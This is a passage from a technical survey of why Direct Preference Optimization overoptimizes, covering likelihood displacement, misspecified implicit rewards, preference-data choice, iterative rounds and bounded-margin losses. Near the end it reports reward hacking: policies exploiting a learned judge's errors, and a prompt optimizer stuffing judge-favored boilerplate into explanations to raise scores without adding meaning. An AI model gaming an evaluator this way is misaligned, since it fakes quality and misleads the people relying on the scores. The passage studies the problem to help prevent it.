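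Displacement is usually harmless when there are many good ways to answer. If a 100-token response loses 7 nats, each token becomes only about 7% less likely on average. Shifts in probability toward slightly different wordings can account for a loss of this size. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success in general instruction following that displacement is often benign there. It is more dangerous when both responses in a pair share the property that training is meant to preserve, such as refusing, and the main alternative is the opposite behavior. The drop in the chosen response's log-probability does not distinguish the two cases.

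### Warning signs in the next-token distribution

Shi and colleagues found that a higher likelihood of chosen responses did not reliably improve a model's output. They also looked for signs that this likelihood had fallen too far. Larger gaps between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses did not help either, and for DPO and IPO, very large gaps often coincided with a falling win probability after about 1,000 steps. The best models usually had intermediate likelihoods for both kinds of response.

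They tracked the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the one from the chosen response starts with a probability of 0.8. The entropy is then 0.72 bits. As that token's probability falls, the entropy rises to 1 bit at 0.5, then returns to 0.72 bits at 0.2. Rising entropy can therefore accompany a useful increase in variety, while a later fall suggests that other tokens have overtaken those in the chosen responses. For DPO and IPO, entropy often began to fall at about the same time as win probability.

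As hinge-loss models deteriorated, their entropy instead kept rising, but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens shrank, so sampling produced unlikely tokens more often. Shi and colleagues link this to errors such as switching languages mid-answer. Displacement can thus make a policy either too concentrated or too random, and one metric will not detect both. Diversity across prompts was a poor warning sign by itself, because it could keep increasing after entropy and quality had begun to fall.

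Both measures take little compute, but Shi and colleagues give no threshold that would apply to other models. Some tasks, such as choosing a random number, need high entropy.

### Changing the loss to protect chosen responses

DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), adds a penalty when a chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. It replaces the DPO margin with

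m − βλ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x))),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Shi and colleagues print a formula that compares the chosen response with the rejected one, although their text describes the comparison with the reference model.) In the worked pair from the first section, both versions had a DPO loss of 0.313. With λ = 5, the version in which the chosen response gained 3 nats keeps that loss. The version in which it lost 7 nats now has a loss of 2.58.

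The penalty also prevents useful decreases in probability. If it applied to every response the reference model can write, every policy except the reference model would incur it, because raising some probabilities requires lowering others. The restriction is looser with a finite dataset, but a large λ still largely keeps the policy from lowering the probability of the chosen responses, even if they are mediocre. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this could reduce variety and eventually quality.

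Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f below 1, which weakens the part of the gradient that lowers that response's probability. In the earlier gradient example, the chosen log-probability fell by 1 unit and the gap grew by 2. At the start of training, f = 0.9 would reduce these changes to 0.8 and 1.7. With f = 0.5, the chosen log-probability would not fall, but the gap would grow by only 0.5. Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this trade-off occurs when the chosen and rejected gradients have a positive inner product and the rejected gradient is large enough. On UltraFeedback test pairs, the inner product was positive 71% of the time for a Llama 3 8B model after SFT.

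DPO-Shift improves quality less consistently than it improves likelihood. On MT-Bench, 7 of the 16 settings tested beat DPO for Llama 3 8B, but only 3 of 16 did for Qwen 2 7B. With f = 0.5, Llama scored 6.12, compared with 6.51 for DPO and 6.74 for the best setting. Perplexity on held-out chosen responses was far lower than with DPO (4.5 instead of 19.0), but perplexity measures likelihood, which DPO-Shift is designed to protect. DPO-Shift won a separate comparison for f close to 1, but the judge's criteria included closeness to a reference answer, which favors such a method. Setting f above 1 is dangerous, since Llama soon produced unreadable text at f = 1.05.

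Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO similarly uses separate β coefficients for chosen and rejected responses. It beat DPO, IPO and SLiC on their mathematics tests. In poem generation, with the chosen coefficient at 0.1, lowering the rejected coefficient below 0.08 no longer helped consistently. They warn that setting the rejected coefficient too low makes training resemble SFT and harms generalization.

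Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, propose a method that changes the measure of drift from which DPO is derived. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalizes drift only on the dataset's responses. At that objective's optimum, each of these responses has at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. This condition nearly always holds when the dataset has two responses per prompt. Like the null-space argument, the theorem shows that the loss permits such drops in probability, but not that training produces them.

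Their alternative, SquaredPO, avoids this bound by replacing the implicit reward β · log t with β · (log t)/t, where t = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). This penalizes a falling chosen response much more heavily. It also lets a smaller drop in the rejected response's probability produce the same margin. With β = 0.1, a fall to 17% of its reference probability contributes 1 to the margin, whereas DPO needs a fall of 10 nats. A drawback is that the new reward peaks at t = e, so the loss gives no incentive to make a chosen response more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model. In summarization experiments with Llama 3 8B Instruct, Pipano and colleagues found less displacement and more resistance to overoptimization than with DPO. Performance on standard benchmarks was competitive but not clearly better.

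## Third cause: the implicit reward is wrong or generalizes badly

DPO can lower quality even when the pairs cover every response and labels are unlimited. Sometimes no setting of the model's weights reproduces the true reward. In other cases the implicit reward fits the pairs well but is inaccurate on new responses.

### When no available policy fits the true reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some distributions, and therefore only some implicit rewards. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels DPO chooses the available implicit reward that minimizes

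Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p_true(y, y′) ‖ p_implicit(y, y′)).

The sum runs over pairs of responses, n counts how often people compared the two, and the two p's are the true and implied probabilities that a person prefers y to y′. If some policy reproduces the true reward, that policy makes every term zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise, the estimator is misspecified. A better fit on some pairs then means a worse fit on others, and the counts determine the compromise.

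The example has one prompt, three responses and a policy with a single weight θ. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives each response a probability of one third. Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0. At most one of A and B can therefore have a higher implicit reward than C, although both have higher true rewards.

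Suppose β is 1 and 90% of comparisons are between A and C, with 5% for each of the other two pairs. People prefer A to C 73% of the time, and fitting this requires a positive θ, which makes B less likely. The loss is lowest at θ = 0.60.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between A and C | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 1.87 |
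| DPO, equal numbers of comparisons | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

With the unbalanced comparisons, the policy ends up worse than the reference model, even though the labels are accurate and unlimited. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves θ in the wrong direction when comparisons between A and C make up more than about 65% of the total. RLHF avoids this because it maximizes reward over the policy's own responses, regardless of how often people compared each pair. With an accurate reward model and exact optimization, the policy's reward cannot end up lower than it started.

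The reference model gives each response a probability of one third, so coverage is full and no policy can make any response more than three times as likely. Full coverage does not help here because guarantees based on it also require the implicit reward to be accurate on the data, which this policy cannot achieve. More labels would only bring DPO closer to the same wrong answer.

The failure also differs from likelihood displacement, in which the gap between the chosen and rejected responses still grows. Here B loses probability and A gains it, although people usually prefer B to A. This happens at the exact minimum of the loss, so a better optimizer would not prevent it.

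One weight for three responses is an extreme restriction, and the general analysis relies on an approximation that is accurate only for large β. The example proves that the failure can happen, but not that it is common in language models.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives every response in the training data an extra trainable number, δ, and adds it to the implicit reward in the loss. Unrestricted, these numbers could fit all the labels and leave the policy untrained. AuxDPO therefore requires that

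E_ref[δ(x, y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x)] = 0.

For large β, the RLHF optimum depends on the reward r only through the same average, with r in place of δ. Adding a δ that meets the condition therefore changes the reward but not the policy RLHF chooses, so δ can account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent.

In the example, the condition requires A and B to have the same δ. The implicit rewards plus δ can then match the true rewards exactly, with θ = −0.5/β, regardless of the comparison counts. At β = 1 the expected reward is 2.20, below RLHF's 2.42, because the approximation is rough at that β. The two solutions converge as β grows.

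Enforcing the condition across a whole dataset takes too much computation for large models, so the practical version penalizes violations within each batch. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO, while IPO and DPO-Positive reached about 32%. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects they list, and AuxDPO lowered it in none. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO reached 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%, a smaller gap.

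In further runs with 20 seeds each, AuxDPO had a clear advantage when only a small adapter or the last layer was trainable. This fits the theory, because such a policy can represent fewer rewards. But the other results measure ranking accuracy, which is a poor guide to output quality. There is also no plot of quality against KL divergence, so it remains unclear whether AuxDPO delays overoptimization.

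### Does the equivalence with RLHF depend on the reference model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO can fail for a different reason. They claim that it matches RLHF only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the chosen response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. According to the closed form of that policy,

log(π_opt(y_w|x)/π_opt(y_l|x)) = log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))/β.

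For example, let β be 0.1 and the reward difference 1, and suppose the reference model's log-probability is 20 nats lower for the chosen response than for the rejected one. RLHF closes only 10 nats of this gap, so its optimal policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability. They argue that DPO would keep raising the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's without limit, and so optimizes a different objective.

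This argument depends on how people label the pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that 27% of labels favor the other response. The average DPO loss over all the labels is

−0.73 · log σ(m) − 0.27 · log σ(−m),

which has its minimum at m = 1. With β = 0.1, the gap shrinks from 20 nats to 10, exactly as under RLHF. More generally, DPO's population optimum equals the RLHF optimum if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons cover all the responses and the policy can represent any distribution. It does not matter which response the reference model favors.

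The failure case does not meet the first of these conditions, because all its labels favor y_w. The DPO loss then has no finite optimum. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the RLHF optimum prefers, but they still place DPO's optimum at infinity.

Their proof shows the same problem. It compares the loss at the RLHF optimum with the loss of a policy that has a slightly larger margin. The reference model's probabilities cancel out of the difference, so the result would be the same if the reference model strongly favored the chosen response. One-way labels break the equivalence whether or not the reference model favors the chosen response, and Bradley-Terry labels restore it in both cases.

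One-way labels are common because many datasets have a single label per pair. They cause the overfitting that Azar and colleagues described, and a better reference model would not remove it. A poor reference model can still do harm, but RLHF and DPO share the optimum that favors a rejected response.

Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward term averaged 0.20 nats, while the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47 nats. The 45.5% is therefore close to the share of pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, and that share partly reflects differences in length. At β = 0.1, a reward term of 0.20 nats implies an average reward difference of 0.02, or a 50.5% preference, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

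Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), subtracts a target from the DPO margin. The target grows as the reference model's probabilities for the two responses shrink. As printed, it exceeds 10²¹ for responses with log-probabilities near −50, so the experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate was 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO. When they first fine-tuned the reference model on rejected responses from 20% of the data, the rates were 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. This suggests that CPO's target helps when the reference model is bad. The experiments do not test the claim about equivalence, because they included no RLHF run.

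### Implicit and explicit rewards on unfamiliar data

Rafailov and colleagues asked in 2023 how DPO would generalize beyond its training distribution compared with an explicit reward model. The answer matters for overoptimization because, as the policy drifts, its responses move outside that distribution.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward on the same preference data. They trained each base model (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena conversations or Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with three seeds. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five others.

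Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, both kinds of reward ranked about 77% of the familiar pairs correctly. On the other datasets, accuracy was 63.5% for implicit rewards and 66.3% for explicit ones, and the explicit reward was ahead in all nine combinations. The implicit reward did better on some individual test sets. For Gemma 2B trained on Arena, it was about one point more accurate on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another set of chat comparisons.

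The difference also affected the policies. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma 2B, labeling the policy's new responses with either the explicit or the implicit reward. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% after ordinary DPO to 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one. This is more direct evidence than accuracy on fixed pairs, though it comes from one small model. Explicit rewards also lost about ten points of accuracy on unfamiliar data, so a separate reward model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

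### Why rewording confuses the implicit reward

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how the two rewards are computed. An explicit reward is a linear function of the hidden vector that the network produces for the whole response. Responses that mean the same thing often have similar hidden vectors, so raising the reward of one often raises the reward of the others. The implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others at the same position.

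Suppose a model answers "Yes" with probability 0.5, "Sure" with 0.3, and "No" and "Nope" with 0.1 each. The training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". If the hidden vectors stay fixed, a small DPO step changes the four log-probabilities in these proportions:

| Token | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | +0.6 |
| No (rejected) | −1.4 |
| Sure | −0.4 |
| Nope | −0.4 |

"Sure" loses probability although it means the same as "Yes", and the step does not separate it from "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed hidden vectors and one-token responses, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% throughout training. An explicit reward can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden vectors separate good answers from bad ones.

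They tested this on four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, this time training all the weights. In each training pair, the preferred response agreed with a statement and the rejected one disagreed. Both kinds of reward learned to rank these pairs perfectly. On paraphrases of the same responses, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's fell to 2%. This is far below chance, so training had pushed the implicit rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

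The effect was weaker on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and reported these average accuracies:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
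| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did much worse than explicit ones when the wording changed but the task stayed the same. After training on UltraFeedback, however, they did ten points better on mathematics and code, so explicit rewards don't always generalize better. Razin and colleagues don't explain this result. They also found a larger gap on familiar UltraFeedback pairs than Lin and colleagues did, perhaps partly because Lin and colleagues had tuned DPO's settings for accuracy on that dataset.

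Another proposed explanation is that an implicit reward is harder to learn than an explicit one, because the same model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia 1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, even though the model wrote no correct routes.

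### Telling the causes apart

Diagnosing the cause of a decline requires samples from the policy and additional tests. The signs in the table are inferences from the mechanisms and experiments, not a validated procedure.

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | The bad responses are of a kind that no training pair contains | An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs misjudges them too, and labels on the policy's own responses help |
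| Likelihood displacement | On the training prompts, chosen responses lose probability to responses with a different meaning | Removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores stops the loss |
| Misspecified reward | The policy misranks kinds of response that many training pairs compare directly | More labels in the same proportions do not help, but changing the proportions or training more of the weights does |
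| Poor generalization | Implicit-reward accuracy is high on held-out pairs but drops on paraphrases of them | An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs keeps more of its accuracy |

The most informative of these checks is to train an explicit reward model on the same pairs, then have people label new pairs of responses from a late checkpoint. If the explicit and implicit rewards both rank the new pairs badly, the training data probably lack the necessary information. If only the implicit reward ranks them badly, the data probably contained that information and DPO failed to use it, although the explicit model could also have done better because of knowledge from pretraining.

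Displacement can produce the same result, because a policy that has moved probability from "No" to "Yes" also gives "Yes" the higher implicit reward. Checking for displacement first makes sense because it requires only sampling responses to the training prompts before and after DPO, with no new labels or reward model.

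## Choosing and refreshing the preference data

Developers can reduce overoptimization without changing the loss by choosing better responses for the preference pairs. A pair is on-policy if the model being trained wrote both responses, and off-policy if they came from people or other models. UltraFeedback is the standard off-policy dataset. Responses sampled from the reference model match those of the model being trained only at the start of training, so on-policy pairs become outdated as training continues.

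The source of the preference pairs affects drift because the loss constrains the policy mainly on responses like those in the data. Pairs from the reference model cover the policy's initial responses but may include few excellent answers. Stronger models provide better answers, but their pairs may not cover the policy's mistakes.

### On-policy pairs, off-policy pairs and mixtures

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested when fresh samples help, using tasks with a known true reward. In two tasks, shorter responses were better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best ones. In another, the best responses were of average length for the data, and the model already wrote responses of that length often.

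Fresh samples improved the true reward when short responses were best, but made little difference when responses of average length were best. An on-policy version of DPO, which sampled several responses, ranked them with a reward model and paired them, beat offline DPO and reinforcement learning on the short-response tasks. All methods did about equally well on the other task. Fresh samples therefore seem most valuable when good answers are unlikely under the starting model. But the reward model also has to judge those answers correctly, and Tajwar and colleagues note that this requires preference data with broader coverage than the reference model provides.

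Off-policy pairs don't always cause more likelihood displacement. Offline DPO lowered the likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses for Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following comparisons, but it raised the likelihood of chosen responses for Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger model and to UltraFeedback's pairs, whose responses differ more in meaning because they often come from models of different ability.

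Preference data can combine good chosen responses with examples of the model's own failures. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, added on-policy rejected responses to UltraFeedback pairs and trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from Tülu 3, an open training recipe. With good chosen responses, making 10% of the data on-policy raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5% to 39.4%, and 20% gave 39.2%. With weaker chosen responses, 10% raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. The TruthfulQA score fell by about two points with the good chosen responses. They warn that too much on-policy data can make training unstable, but they tested no more than 20%. They also didn't measure KL divergence, so it is unclear whether the mixtures reduced drift.

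### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from distributions π_w and π_l. Pan and colleagues prove that the DPO optimum is then

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))^(1/β).

A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. If it appears in neither, the ratio of the two frequencies is 0/0 and the data do not determine its probability.

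The exponent magnifies small differences between the chosen and rejected responses. For example, suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers, 30% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected responses are good. At β = 1, 30% of the optimal policy's answers are good, the same share as among the chosen responses. At β = 0.1, the share rises to 98%. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses fundamentally limits DPO, but under their formula the optimal policy can be much better than those responses when β is small.

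Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per response. SFT on the chosen responses reduced the average to 4.4, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 81, with nearly every word a new heading. A reader who prefers three headings to two would presumably not want 81, so this is overoptimization of a single feature.

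The same extrapolation can be useful. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 3B to those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 from training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which came from much stronger models and a GPT-4o judge. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, although Qwen 2.5 3B itself scored only 17.8.

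They then built 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models of different sizes. Performance improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as the starting model's own, but made little difference after that.

Pan and colleagues started from the same SFT model but found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered more. The table shows their gains in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

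| Change to the pairs | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Better chosen responses, similar gap | 7.1 to 8.7 |
| Wider gap and somewhat better chosen responses | 3.0 to 4.6 |
| Wider gap, identical chosen responses | 0.8 to 1.4 |

Both papers find that widening an already clear gap between chosen and rejected responses adds little. They disagree about how much the quality of the chosen responses matters, partly because they use different measures. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, better chosen responses added at most three points on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, and Geng and colleagues average over many tests of that kind. It seems sensible to use chosen responses at least as good as the model's own, make sure the gap is clear, and spend any remaining effort on improving the chosen responses. Neither paper plots quality against drift, so their results do not show whether better pairs delay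 the decline in quality or only raise quality at every level of drift.

Training on preference pairs can make a model worse even when both responses are excellent. The Tülu model performed worse than before DPO when it was trained to prefer responses from Qwen 2.5 72B to those from the 32B or 14B version, and the likelihood of both the preferred and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that training was suppressing responses better than the model's own.

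A preference label alone does not distinguish such a pair from a pair with one good and one bad response. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds the difference between the two responses' ratings to the loss. One of its methods uses a squared penalty to pull the margin toward this difference, so training no longer keeps widening the margin between responses that differ only slightly in quality.

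### How many pairs help before quality falls

The number of preference pairs it takes for performance to peak varies widely. Many weakly regularized Pythia runs did best after about 23,000 pairs, while Zephyr was still improving after three passes through a larger dataset.

A theoretical model from Geng and colleagues helps explain why adding more pairs of the same kind may not improve results. In the model, a student classifier learns to prefer a weak teacher's labels to those of an even weaker teacher. Each classifier is a vector of weights, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that vector and the correct one. On average, each update moves the student along the difference between the teachers' vectors. Part of that difference points toward the correct vector, because the better teacher is closer to it, and the rest consists of the teachers' errors.

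Suppose the student is 77% accurate, the teachers are 75% and 53% accurate, and the errors of all three are unrelated. The student's accuracy rises to 78% and then declines toward 65% as it learns the teachers' errors. Every update uses new pairs, so repetition does not cause the decline, and training on more pairs from the same teachers after the peak would only lower the student's accuracy further.

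Adding prompts can also change whether chosen responses gain or lose probability. In a small simulated problem, Tajwar and colleagues found that the chosen responses gained probability with few prompts and lost it with many. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, saw a similar change in a language model. A training step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of another with a similar meaning, while a step on the whole dataset lowered the probability of many chosen responses. They attribute this to interference between related responses.

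Developers therefore have to find the useful number of pairs by experiment. For example, they can train on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 pairs and compare quality and drift at several checkpoints of each run.

### Checking whether a dataset suits a model

Tajwar and colleagues measure coverage by the average probability that the reference model assigns to the dataset's responses. Before training, a developer can use the reference model to score the responses in about 500 pairs, along with one response per prompt sampled from that model at temperature 1. The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results.

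| Measure | Model's own samples | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability per token | −0.60 | −0.85 | −1.25 |
| Share of responses below −1.10 per token | 1% | 12% | 55% |
| Average length in tokens | 210 | 260 | 180 |

Only 1% of the model's own samples fall below the cutoff of −1.10. If the pairs came from this model, about 2% would contain a response below it. In this dataset at least 55% do, so the data is strongly off-policy, mainly because of the rejected responses. Total log-probabilities would not show this clearly. The rejected responses are less likely per token but shorter, so their totals average −225, close to the −221 average for the chosen responses.

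Lowering the probability of rejected responses that are already unlikely can concentrate probability on whatever the model already favors. The developer could replace those responses with samples from the model and have a judge compare the samples with the chosen responses. If the chosen responses are the unlikely ones, SFT on them before DPO would bring the reference model closer to the data. If nearly every response looks unlikely, the cause may be a formatting error, such as the wrong chat template.

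High log-probabilities do not guarantee good coverage. Responses sampled at low temperature have high probabilities but little variety, and repetitive text also has high probabilities. Comparing the full distribution of log-probabilities with that of the model's own samples helps detect these problems, as does reading some pairs from both ends of the distribution. Per-token averages vary more for short responses, so the comparison should use responses of similar length.

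The last check is how often the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. If it is longer in 68% of pairs, a rule that always picks the longer response ranks 68% correctly, and an implicit reward with 70% accuracy may have learned little more than a preference for length. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025), response length rose sharply during DPO while the win rate fell substantially. Developers can rebalance the pairs so that the chosen response is longer about half the time, although this may discard useful examples if longer answers are better.

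### Refreshing the pairs in rounds

Even a well-matched dataset becomes less representative of the policy's outputs as training changes the policy. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed collecting new comparisons during training. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on the result. The method works with DPO, IPO and SLiC.

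Many developers refresh the data in larger rounds instead:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have people, a reward model or a language model judge them.
3. Pair a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one and discard near-ties.
4. Train the policy on the new pairs for a limited number of steps.
5. Make the trained policy the new reference model, which sets every margin back to zero.
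6. Measure quality and the KL divergence from the original reference model, then repeat.

Asking AI judges for scores may work better than asking them to pick a winner. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Direct Advantage Regression* that the judges agreed with people more often when giving scores.

Resetting the reference model also weakens regularization. If every round reached its exact optimum for the same reward r, the policy after T rounds would be

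π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp(T · r(x, y)/β),

where π_0 is the original reference model. A single round with coefficient β/T has the same optimum, so three rounds at β = 0.1 allow as much drift as one at 0.033. Kim and colleagues prove that in a simplified model repeated rounds converge to the best response, but their proof assumes that the judge uses the true reward. The exponent multiplies a judge's errors by T as well.

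Kim and colleagues also tested two rounds on the Tülu SFT model, starting from UltraFeedback. In each round they replaced the chosen responses with the latest model's best samples, as ranked by a reward model. The first-round model won 52.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. The second-round model won 52.1% against the first-round model and 58.6% against ordinary DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two win rates would imply only about 55% for the third, so noise or an inconsistent judge may account for some of the gain.

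Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, found larger gains with Llama 3 70B, which improved in each of three rounds. In the version that sampled new responses throughout training, the win rate over the SFT model on AlpacaEval prompts was 85.5% after one round and 93.8% after three. But the same reward model guided the training and scored the results, so the experiment could not detect whether the trained model was exploiting the reward model's errors.

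Refreshing the preference data provides feedback on responses the policy has only recently begun to generate, including those that gained probability by accident in an earlier round. It also brings the loss's squared penalty closer to a true KL penalty, until the policy drifts again. Refreshing does not prevent likelihood displacement, so filtering by CHES score may still be necessary.

Refreshing only the rejected responses turns DPO into something close to SFT. The average gradient of the log-probability over a policy's own samples is zero, so early in training the rejected responses contribute almost nothing on average, apart from a weak KL penalty. Pan and colleagues found similar performance on UltraFeedback, where this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% and SFT on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large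 Language Models* similarly attributes nearly all the gains from reinforcement learning on AI feedback to SFT data generated by a weaker model than the judge. Developers who have excellent responses should therefore try SFT on them before paying for repeated comparisons.

### The judge as a new proxy

When a judge labels fresh samples from the policy, the policy can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this with a gold reward model as the true judge and a second reward model, trained on the gold model's preferences, as the learned judge. When Llama 3 8B was trained online with the true judge, it won 78.6% of comparisons with the SFT model. With the learned judge it won 57.3%, less than the 70.5% for offline DPO on a fixed dataset labelled by the true judge. As online training with the learned judge continued, that judge's scores kept rising while the true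 judge's scores fell.

Judges based on language models have similar weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote an AI agent's prompt to raise its scores. The optimizer wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of terms the judge favored, which raised the score without adding meaning. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small subset used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set. The optimizer changed prompts rather than model weights, but training a policy on the judge's choices would reward the same behavior.

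Updating the judge can reduce overoptimization. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization shrank over successive rounds as the reward models became more accurate, although the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was most robust but somewhat limited flexibility. These were RLHF experiments, but restarting should also keep drift from accumulating in iterative DPO. In every round, people should label a sample of the newest responses to recheck the judge.

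## Losses with bounded margins, length control or a moving reference

Developers who cannot improve their preference pairs can change the loss instead. The changes below give the margin a finite target, correct for length, drop the reference model, or update it during training. None of them has a guarantee against overoptimization, unlike some losses in the next section.

### A finite target for the margin

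DPO has no finite optimum when every label for a pair favors the same response, and Azar and colleagues conclude that its regularization weakens as labels become more one-sided. They derive IPO from a different objective, the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the data, minus the usual KL penalty. That probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward can grow without limit, so the penalty always has some effect.

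Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows the probability of A that minimizes each loss. IPO follows Azar and colleagues' convention, in which the target difference in log-ratios is 1/(2β).

| Loss | β | 80% of labels favor A | 99% favor A | 100% favor A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |
| DPO | 10 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 1 |
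| SLiC | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 or more |
| SLiC | 10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 or more |
| IPO | 1 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| IPO | 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

If p is the share of labels that favor A over B, the optimal difference in log-ratios is log(p/(1 − p))/β for DPO and (2p − 1)/(2β) for IPO. With β = 10 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, raising p from 0.99 to 1 moves DPO's optimal probability of A from 0.61 to 1 and barely changes IPO's. SLiC's entries in the last column are lower limits because its loss is flat beyond a margin of 1.

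The last column applies to every pair with a single label. In practice, training stops long before reaching DPO's optimum, and Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping also limits this kind of overfitting. Their experiments compared DPO and IPO only on toy problems with three or four responses.

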